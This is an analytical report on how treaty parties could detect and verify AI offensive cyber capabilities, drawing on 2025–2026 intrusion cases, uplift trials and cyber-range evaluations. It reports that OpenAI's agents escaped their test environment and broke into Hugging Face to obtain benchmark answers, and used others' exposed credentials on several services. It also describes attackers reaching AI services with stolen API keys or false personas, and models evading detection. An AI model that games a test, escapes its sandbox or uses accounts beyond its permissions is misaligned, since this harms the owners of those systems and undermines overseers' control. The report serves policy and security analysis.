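While the attack was under way, another outsider, the security company HiddenLayer, came across two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen data. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 of the files. SC Media reports 544 files listed and 510 retrieved, with upload times spanning 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about 8% of the campaign.

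Unlike a victim's logs, these files include the attacker's own working material. They show how much the agents did in a short time. HiddenLayer's analysts judged that a human team would normally have spread the same work over weeks or months. The files reveal much less about the purpose of the attack. The agents were looking for test answers, but their tools went well beyond what that required and could just as well have belonged to an intruder with far broader aims.

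One clue that the intruder was being tested was a tool that searched the stolen systems for the names of the ExploitGym benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service. Anyone who read the tool's code before 21 July could have guessed the link to ExploitGym and narrowed the suspects to people running AI hacking tests. But HiddenLayer published its analysis after Hugging Face and OpenAI had explained the motive, so the analysis is weak evidence that an analyst would have made the connection unaided.

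A state could have collected all this as it happened. The repositories were open to anyone throughout the campaign, and the retrieved files remained available afterwards through VirusTotal, a service researchers use to examine suspicious files. A treaty party that already monitors public code for stolen data could add signs of AI agents to its searches with little extra work. This would work only if the agents stored their files somewhere public, which a spy agency's AI agents presumably wouldn't do.

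### The contacts that nobody reported at the time

OpenAI's agents also used other people's accounts, which attracted much less attention. In its update of 28 July, the company said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face campaign, and a few more during other tests. In two of the four, they only read data. OpenAI said it would notify the owners itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal, a cloud-computing company, also said the agents had accessed its systems.

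CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the July breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent used someone's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, other agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository there, and one of those agents set up a small web application. OpenAI has no evidence that these events were connected to the July attack.

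The company disclosed the two incidents on 26 August, 105 days after the first and 92 days after the second. Hugging Face's July disclosure didn't mention them, and Hugging Face may not have noticed them, because they would have looked much like a user logging in, searching and uploading something. The same developer's agents were therefore easy to detect when they took over part of a company's infrastructure, but much harder to detect when they used an account as its owner might.

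### GTG-1002, autumn 2025

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the first to notice the GTG-1002 campaign. It detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it published about two months later, on 13 November. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

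Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports. Some victims may already have seen an intruder on their networks. But Anthropic had the attackers' exchanges with the model, so it could link the attacks to one another and to an AI, and see that people were supervising the operation.

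Anthropic, an American company, could detect GTG-1002 because the Chinese state hackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect. If they had used an unreleased Chinese model, only its developer would have had a comparable view. So GTG-1002 is a poor guide to how a treaty party would detect a rival that uses its own models.

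Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, links 37 numbered groups to a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Some of these groups may not have been breaking into networks, and many may have done little harm. But few outsiders could have compiled a list that long, which suggests that developers see much that others don't.

### Attackers who exposed their own tools

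Outsiders identified the model on their own in a campaign that Unit 42 described on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking attacker, who Unit 42 believes is based in Zhuhai, was running DeepSeek's model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The agent accidentally exposed the attacker's home directory to the internet, including configuration files, target lists and the agent's session logs. Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the attacker's instructions to the models.

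The logs also let Unit 42 partly judge how much the person had directed. In a session from 7 May, it found an initial task and no later instructions, while the agent chose its targets, gave up on one product and moved to another. Unit 42 couldn't rule out instructions missing from the logs, and the attacker had emptied some directories before anyone saw them. The logs are still far better evidence of autonomy than any victim is likely to have.

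The autonomous part of the campaign compromised none of its targets. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A list of victims alone would therefore have given a misleading impression of what the AI could do.

The campaign also left traces with AI developers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the same attacker. The attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek may have records like those that exposed GTG-1002, though Unit 42 didn't need them.

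Similar mistakes exposed attackers in Latin America. Trend Micro found a badly secured server belonging to a group that had been attacking governments and companies there since late 2025. The server contained conversations between the attacker and an AI agent. In September 2026, Unit 42 described two campaigns in the region, one of which had targeted Mexican government bodies. Some of the attackers may be the same ones Trend Micro found, so the two reports shouldn't be counted as independent cases until that has been checked.

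Unit 42 first suspected AI in the Mexican campaign because the attackers kept failing and trying corrected versions of numbered scripts, though a person could have done the same. Its suspicion grew much stronger when it found a chat program for language models on a server the attackers were using. Earlier reports by the security companies Gambit and CloudSEK had named Claude and GPT-4.1 among the models. This evidence shows that the attackers had help from AI, but not that an AI ran the intrusions.

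### Attacks that looked like AI, with no model identified

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, observed what it considers its first AI-driven intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker had a copy of an internal database within an hour, according to a summary of Clark's *AI agent at the wheel*. The signs that an AI was driving the attack included its speed and its work on several tasks at once. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that Sysdig described the attack as led by an AI agent after the initial break-in. That description falls short of an end-to-end AI attack, because a person may have carried out the break-in.

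Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026, describes a ransomware intrusion that took less than ten hours. Unit 42 thinks it would normally have taken human operators about two weeks. During negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier AI models. The attacker had reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found scripts that looked AI-written, files of structured notes that agents had passed to each other, and calls to several frontier models in parallel. The attacker also had the agent leave an 80-page report on the victim's security.

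Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous, but it also says the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. The breach was therefore AI-assisted under the threshold's definition. The company didn't publicly name the models.

Unit 42 reported three more cases in October and November. On 15 October it described an AI-powered espionage campaign against government Linux systems, and on 21 October a criminal who planned and carried out several kinds of attack with AI. On 12 November it described attackers who used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, against semiconductor, defence and civil-society organisations. It listed DeepSeek among the topics of the last two reports. If those attackers used DeepSeek's public models, the cases are evidence of what people can do with publicly available models, but provide little evidence about any unreleased model in China.

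### Test breaches and late notices

Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have disclosed breaches by their models during tests. A developer that searches its test records can find an intrusion that the victim missed or took for an ordinary attack, but outsiders depend on the developer to search and report what it finds.

A notice can also come too late to be useful. An intruder entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government was told only on 10 September, 84 days later. During that period, OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra and released the model. A treaty party relying on notices this slow could learn about a model's first attack after the model had gone on sale.

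### Who noticed and who identified the model

| Case | Who noticed first | Time taken | Did outsiders recognise an AI? | Who identified the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | About two months from detection to publication | Anthropic told them | Anthropic |
| Sysdig's case, May 2026 | Sysdig | Observed on 10 May; database taken within an hour | Yes, after the break-in | Nobody publicly |
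| DeepSeek campaign, reported July 2026 | Unit 42, from exposed files | 84 days from the logged session to the report | Yes | Unit 42, without the developer |
| OpenAI agents using Hugging Face accounts, May 2026 | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known | 92 to 105 days until publication | No public sign of it | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face | About two days after entry | Yes | OpenAI, nine days after entry |
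| Mexican campaign, 2026 | Security companies | Attack in April; Unit 42's report in September | Yes, as assistance | Earlier outside reports |
| Ransomware case, reported September 2026 | Not public | Attack took under ten hours | Yes, and the attacker confirmed it | Nobody publicly |

The times in the table don't all measure the same thing. For example, Unit 42 may have found the DeepSeek logs weeks before it published them, and the nine days for Hugging Face run from entry to OpenAI's own discovery.

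In these accounts, governments mostly were told about the intrusions by companies. They may have known more than the accounts show, because an intelligence service that recognised a rival's AI would have good reasons not to announce it. Public cases can therefore show what companies detected, which is only a minimum for what a well-equipped state could detect.

### How much capability an intrusion proves

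The Hugging Face attack revealed an ability that OpenAI hadn't announced. On 16 July, 22 days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra, anyone could read that an AI had broken into the production systems of a major technology company. From 21 July, it was also public that the AI was OpenAI's. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release and that no outsider could have tested.

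The evidence for the autonomous-attack threshold still depended on the developer. Hugging Face correctly said that the attack was autonomous from end to end, but its records would have looked much the same if a person had picked the target and approved the main stages. Only OpenAI's account established that nobody had. Without that account, a treaty party could have been confident that an AI chose most of the steps, but not that the AI chose the goal.

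OpenAI says that its models also found and used zero-days during the intrusion, a claim that a victim or software maker can check by examining the flaws. However, a flaw in one company's data-processing software may be much easier to find than one in Firefox or OpenBSD. Finding such a flaw proves that a model can discover some unknown vulnerabilities, but not that it matches skilled researchers on hardened targets.

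A successful intrusion sets a lower bound on what the attacking system can do against a target with those defenses. The bound applies to the models, their harness and their computing power together. OpenAI says its agents used substantial computing power to get out of their test environment, and they worked in large numbers and shared what they learned. One copy of the same model with modest computing power might have failed.

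The agents also had no reason to show everything they could do. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them after they had been inside its systems for two days.

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence of the upper limit of what an AI can do. DeepSeek's agent compromised nothing in the autonomous part of its campaign, but Unit 42 attributes the failures to particular settings on the targets and thinks the agent would have compromised targets with weaker settings. That judgement is plausible, though Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks and the agent never demonstrated the ability. A treaty party should therefore keep its estimate of the agent's upper limit roughly unchanged.

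### The intrusions missing from the record

Public cases are a biased sample of AI intrusions. They became public because a victim caught the intruder, a developer saw the misuse on its service, an attacker made a mistake or, in the ransomware case, the attacker wanted the victim's attention. If a state runs its own model on its own computers, no outside developer can see the misuse. The state also has no reason to demand a ransom, and careful operators make fewer mistakes. Its main risk is that a victim detects the intrusion, and it can choose victims that are poor at detecting intrusions.

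Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 AI-run intrusions take place in a year, half by criminals and half by careful state teams. If 40% of the criminal intrusions and 4% of the state ones become public, the public record will contain 20 criminal cases and 2 state cases. An analyst who took these cases as representative would think states carried out 9% of AI intrusions, when the true figure was 50%.

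The Hugging Face agents probably left more evidence than a state's operators would have. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, describing the agent as mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. But it kept tools and stolen files in public repositories for hours, which a spy would consider a serious failure. So the two days Hugging Face needed to catch the agents are closer to the best a treaty party could hope for than to a typical detection time.

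Security companies also have a reason to overstate AI's role, because they sell defences against AI attacks and a report of a new kind of attacker attracts customers. They may describe an ordinary, heavily automated intrusion as an AI's work. Cases with recovered session logs or a developer's confirmation are reasonably safe from this error, but cases that rest on the attacker's speed and use of trial and error are less so.

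The absence of publicly traced intrusions should therefore do little to reassure a treaty party. Suppose that a rival that has crossed the autonomous-attack threshold has a 10% chance each year of having an intrusion publicly traced to its unreleased model, and that a rival that hasn't crossed it has a 1% chance, to allow for mistaken tracing. If the party initially puts the chance that its rival has crossed the threshold at 30%, a traced intrusion would raise that estimate to 81%, while a year without one would lower it only to 28%.

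## Why novice uplift leaves almost no trace of its own

An intrusion traced to an AI is some evidence of what that AI can do. It is much weaker evidence of novice uplift, because uplift is the difference between what a novice achieves with the AI and what the same novice would have achieved without it, and observers can see only the first.

Suppose a person with little training breaks into eight companies in a year with an AI's help, but would have broken into only three with a search engine and some downloaded tools. The uplift is five companies. The victims' logs record eight intrusions, and they could look the same if a slightly more skilled person had managed all eight without the AI. Even if a treaty party collected every victim's logs, it would have no record of how many companies the person would have broken into without the AI.

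### What the novice would have done otherwise

Beginners would usually have managed some attacks without AI, because they had help long before it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Newcomers to cybercrime have usually started with tools that other people built, and many now rent a finished service instead of learning to attack. The study found little sign that people were using AI to make up for a lack of skill. Low-skilled users got less out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. People who could already program benefited most, and they mostly used AI for routine coding.

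That result may already be out of date. The study appeared in March 2026, so most of its evidence predates the latest coding agents, and a novice whose agent does everything may have no reason to ask for help on a forum. But a novice with AI still has to be compared with one who has working ready-made tools, and that gap is smaller than the gap with a novice who has nothing.

Investigators used to judge an attacker's skill by how complex the attack was. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) warned that this assumption no longer holds when an AI can supply the expertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went further and called sophistication an unreliable signal of who is behind an operation. A novice with modest help looks like a somewhat better attacker but with excellent help may look like an expert, so investigators are most likely to mistake the strongest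 cases of uplift for the work of skilled attackers.

### How low-skilled attackers came to light

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes one such attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or perhaps a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak or reused passwords and no multi-factor authentication, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

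Amazon could judge the attacker's skill because the attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server, including attack plans written by AI, source code and notes in Russian. The notes recorded repeated failures when a target had been patched or had closed the necessary ports. Amazon concluded that the attacker had low-to-medium skill, couldn't compile a custom exploit or repair one that failed, and moved on to easier victims when the AI's plan didn't fit the target.

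The victims had much less evidence. Once inside, the attacker relied on well-known open-source tools that professional security testers also use, and AWS warns that finding these tools on a network doesn't by itself indicate a break-in. The attacker's own software would have been misleading, since its volume and variety would normally suggest a well-resourced team.

Even with access to the files, the size of the uplift is uncertain. Amazon believes that the same scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team, which is plausible for the work inside the victims' networks. But trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old technique that a simple script can automate, and nobody knows how many of the 600 firewalls this person would have entered without AI. The attacker also used at least two commercial AI services. If one had been unavailable, the other might have done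 nearly as well, in which case neither developer's model provided much uplift over what was already on the market.

Anthropic (2025) disclosed in August 2025 that someone had used Claude to develop several variants of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and had sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic had evidence from the seller's activity on its own service and judged that the seller depended on AI to produce working malware. It banned the accounts. A victim would have had locked files and perhaps a copy of the program, neither of which shows whether the author could have written it without AI.

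In this case, a count of AI users would miss the seller's customers, who benefited from an AI without having to use one. Their own uplift may still have been close to zero, because they could have bought ransomware from another seller.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a harder case, in which a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software that runs them. An investigator who found that flaw in use would have had good reason to suspect an expert. The hacktivist also reached Claude with stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI service, and mixed this traffic with the real owners' traffic.

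Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers. That may well be right, but the report contains little evidence of what this person could do without AI, and somebody who thinks of running an operation this way may not be much of a novice. A developer with the account data can see a user fail to understand an error message, which is decent evidence of low skill, but even the developer can't see the same user attempt the attack without the model.

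Labels such as "novice" get harder to apply as the AI does more of the work. The same report describes an espionage group with two operators who were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom had interned at a security company. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A treaty party that captured a few of them could easily have attributed them to an experienced research team.

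Exposed servers continue to reveal attackers' use of AI. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong in June 2026 with the attackers' logs on them. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework exploits and build phishing pages. This establishes that they used AI, but not how skilled they were without it, because skilled people also use AI for these tasks.

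A treaty party can't rely on finds like these, because it can't control which attackers leave their servers unsecured, and a rival's developer has no obligation to share its account data.

### What a doubling does to the yearly total

Even if uplift can't be seen in single cases, it might be visible in the total number of attacks, which should rise if many novices become capable of them. How visible the rise is depends on how many attacks novices were already causing.

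A hypothetical country records 10,000 incidents in a normal year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the usual level) of about 1,000. Novices cause 200 of those incidents, or 2%. If an AI doubled their output, which would be a very large uplift, the expected total would rise to 10,200. The extra 200 incidents are only about a fifth of one standard deviation, so an analyst looking at the yearly figures would have no reason to notice them.

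Suppose the analyst pays attention only to a yearly total above 12,000, which is two standard deviations over the usual level. If the totals follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a total that high in 2.3% of years. The table shows how often a doubling would produce one, and how much seeing one should change a treaty party's estimate that the doubling had happened, starting from 30%.

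| Novices' share of incidents | Incidents added by doubling | Chance of a total above 12,000 | Estimate after such a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 3.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 500 | 6.7% | 56% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 75% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 50% | 90% |

A doubling of novice-caused incidents therefore stands out only when novices already cause about 20% of all incidents, and even then it has a 50% chance of passing the line in any one year. If novices cause 2%, their incidents would have to grow elevenfold to add the same 2,000.

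Waiting for more data helps very slowly, because the noise in a multi-year average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. An analyst would need 100 years of figures, with nothing else changing, for an increase of 200 to equal two standard deviations of that average.

Counting novices' attacks separately would make uplift much easier to detect, but it requires sorting incidents by the attacker's skill. If the novices' 200 incidents also varied by 10%, or 20 a year, a jump to 400 would be unmistakable. However, analysts usually judge an attacker's skill by how sophisticated the attack looks. A novice whose attacks improve enough would no longer be counted as a novice, so the count could even fall when uplift was greatest.

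### Other reasons for a rise

The calculation assumed that only the novices changed. But skilled attackers also have AI, and they may affect the totals more than novices do.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. These are experienced hackers. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. If groups like these caused 20% of the incidents in the invented country, doubling their attacks would add 2,000 incidents a year, ten times as many as doubling the novices' attacks would. An analyst could correctly attribute that increase to AI and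 still mistake the experienced hackers behind it for novices.

TeamT5's figure compares the groups' attacks before and after they adopted AI, but the groups might have become busier anyway because their government wanted more from them. The report gives no attack counts. TeamT5 also couldn't always tell which model the hackers were using, so the increase can't be attributed precisely to one developer.

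More ordinary factors can also change the total. Better detection raises the number of recorded attacks, as does a new law requiring companies to report them. A serious flaw in one popular product can cause thousands of break-ins in a few weeks. Defenders can use AI to patch faster, which could keep the total flat despite a real increase in what novices can do.

Even the choice of what to count can change the total more than novices do. In one criminal operation described in Anthropic's 2026 report, the attackers breached a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Statisticians might record that as one incident or as 200. In the invented country, that difference almost exactly equals the increase from doubling the novices' output.

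### Experiments with and without AI

Researchers can estimate how people would have performed without AI by running a randomised trial. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so the trial compares two groups. If enough people are assigned at random, the group without AI shows roughly what the group with AI would have done unaided. Few such trials exist for cyberattacks, and there seem to be no published ones of people using 2026 models.

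Meta ran an early study of uplift with Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the 62 volunteers as Meta employees, 31 of them offensive security experts and 31 technical staff without that background. They first attempted a simulated attack with access to the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift for either group over the internet alone.

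Everyone in that design got the AI in the second stage, so practice, tiredness or differences between the two challenges could have hidden an effect or made one appear where there was none. The "novices" also had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, which excludes many of the people that states negotiating a treaty would worry about.

The main trial so far is a RAND study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI and half without. Those with AI used models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and using vulnerabilities.

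Most of the differences were statistically insignificant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have helped mainly by giving people the basic skills or the motivation to get started.

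The insignificant result is compatible with no uplift on the easy chain and also with quite a lot. If about half the participants complete a task, two groups of 78 or 79 people will often differ by up to 16 percentage points through chance alone. The novices were only part of the sample, so chance could produce larger differences among them, and a true gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance.

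Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither speedup was statistically significant. Both figures also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower participants finish, it would have changed who was in the comparison as well as how fast they worked.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Someone using an open-weight model with the safeguards removed might have gained more.

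Newer models have probably made these results out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both commercially available. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck. The earlier participants had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

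No novices took part in this new test of models, but it's still strong evidence about these particular tasks. If people without AI almost always fail and an agent succeeds from a plain request, then the uplift for anyone who can install the agent is nearly 100 percentage points. The test didn't measure how many novices would manage the installation, choose a sensible target and avoid getting caught. Nobody was defending the practice targets either, while companies may be using similar agents to protect themselves.

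Other studies from 2026 involved people but had no proper control group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded how 41 volunteers worked with an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, which shows how people use AI but not how they would have done without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one skilled IT professional who was new to such contests, and suggests that an AI framework helped this person take part at a strategic level early on.

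*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a much larger comparison that points the other way. In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less-skilled teams with AI had weaker outcomes. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the less-skilled teams that used it may have differed from those that didn't. I don't think either this contest or the RAND trial settles who gains most.

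### Why uplift at scale needs a model that others can test

The lack of a trace matters less than it might seem. One novice with a better tool is just one more mediocre attacker, so the worry is about a model that uplifts thousands of them. A model that thousands of novices can use is on general sale or free to download, so a rival state can also get it and test it directly, as AISI has done with the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

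A direct test also gives far better evidence than attack totals do. RAND researchers learned that a public agent could complete their challenges using less than $20 of computing, whereas the analyst in the invented country would have needed a century of incident reports to notice a doubling.

A government might try to avoid this by allowing sales only at home, but with so many users, that would be hard to enforce. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, yet TeamT5 found a group it calls Slime22 using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, after its members posed as an engineer running security tests. Criminals also get around such restrictions by stealing API keys. If hackers can reach a foreign model that is on sale, an intelligence service presumably can too.

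Models that aren't for sale are much harder to access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. Such a model gives novices no uplift as long as its developer keeps it secure.

The best counterexample is a state that gives an unreleased model to 5,000 of its own conscripts with little training, which could produce large-scale novice uplift without any public release. A treaty party couldn't buy that model, and the conscripts would look like competent state hackers in the logs. This seems possible, but it would be a strange use of the model. If the model needs only plain requests, as Claude Code did in the RAND test, the state can run more copies of it and do without most of the conscripts. The danger then comes from the model's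 ability to attack by itself, which belongs under the autonomous-attack threshold.

A rival state that tests a model on release day is too late to halt that model's training. If the threshold is what the model could do for an unskilled person, the developer may have crossed it in private months earlier, when rivals had no uplifted attackers to find and no product to test.

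## What rests on the developer's own testing and how far a rival could check it

A developer can test a model months before outsiders see it do anything, so the developer's tests may be the only evidence of what an unreleased model can do. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. A treaty party reading the results has to work out how much it could check.

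### What a tester knows that an observer doesn't

An outsider who finds a zero-day or an intrusion does not know how many attempts failed before one succeeded. A tester can run the same task many times and report how often the model succeeded and what each success cost. A model that succeeds in 30% of its runs needs about 3.3 runs per success on average, so each success costs about 3.3 times as much as a single run.

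A low success rate matters more for some attacks than for others. Five independent runs with a 30% success rate have an 83% chance of at least one success, by the formula used earlier for rediscovery. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program can fail in private as often as the budget allows, so 30% may be enough, but an attacker breaking into a live network may get only one attempt before the defenders notice.

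Published results mix the two measures. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. An agreement would have to specify which figure counts towards the threshold.

### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark gives a model known vulnerabilities and checks whether it can turn them into working exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any command the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program replays the more advanced exploits under several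 random memory layouts, so a model can't pass by copying an address that happened to work once.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. By September, Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated, because Astra had probably learned about old V8 flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead.

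OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence of real skill. But this version is internal to OpenAI, so a rival can't rerun it. A rival could check a public benchmark more easily, but models are also more likely to have memorised it.

Scoring rules can also change the result. In another benchmark, ExploitGym, the model has to capture a hidden string by exploiting a particular flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 strings, but only 157 through the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, including 15 through the intended flaw. Mythos therefore scores about six times as high as its predecessor if every captured string counts, and about ten times as high if the model must use the intended flaw.

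### Simulated networks

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can carry out a long attack. Britain's AISI built one called The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines where a full takeover takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

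Ten runs are too few to confirm the apparent doubling. The 95% interval is 11% to 60% for the first result and 31% to 83% for the second. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement because the earlier version had never finished it.

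The Last Ones range had no active defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alert had no consequences. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy represents a company with much better security and separate corporate, management and research networks. Nobody planted a route through it. The models started with a machine that had network access but no login details, and their only goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password.

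Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
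| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's result is far too large to be due to chance.

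The network was still easier to attack than it should have been. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: no security staff were watching, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as internal ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", so the result mostly shows what they can do once they are inside a network.

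The absence of security staff may matter a lot. Irregular found that Astra succeeded in evading detection 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

For the autonomous-attack threshold, a test like this still has a major advantage over a victim's logs, because AISI knew exactly what instructions the models had received and could say that nobody had directed the steps.

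### The same model in different hands

OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical relied heavily on tests by its own experts. They gave the model a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for a browser build that lacked some of the protections in the official release. Adapting the chain to that release took another 12 hours. An exploit for a hardened operating system took no more than 12 hours.

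Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several zero-days. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

Both findings can be true, because Irregular worked without internet access and covered many more targets, while OpenAI's experts put a great deal of effort into a few. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits in many hardened systems or novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had compromised so that attackers couldn't use the flaws before they were fixed. A foreign government that gave more weight to Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra just below the threshold.

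Writing a benchmark into an agreement is also risky because its difficulty levels may not match how hard the challenges are for models. Irregular sorted its challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A trigger set at a given success rate on "hard" challenges might therefore go off before one set at the same rate on "medium" challenges.

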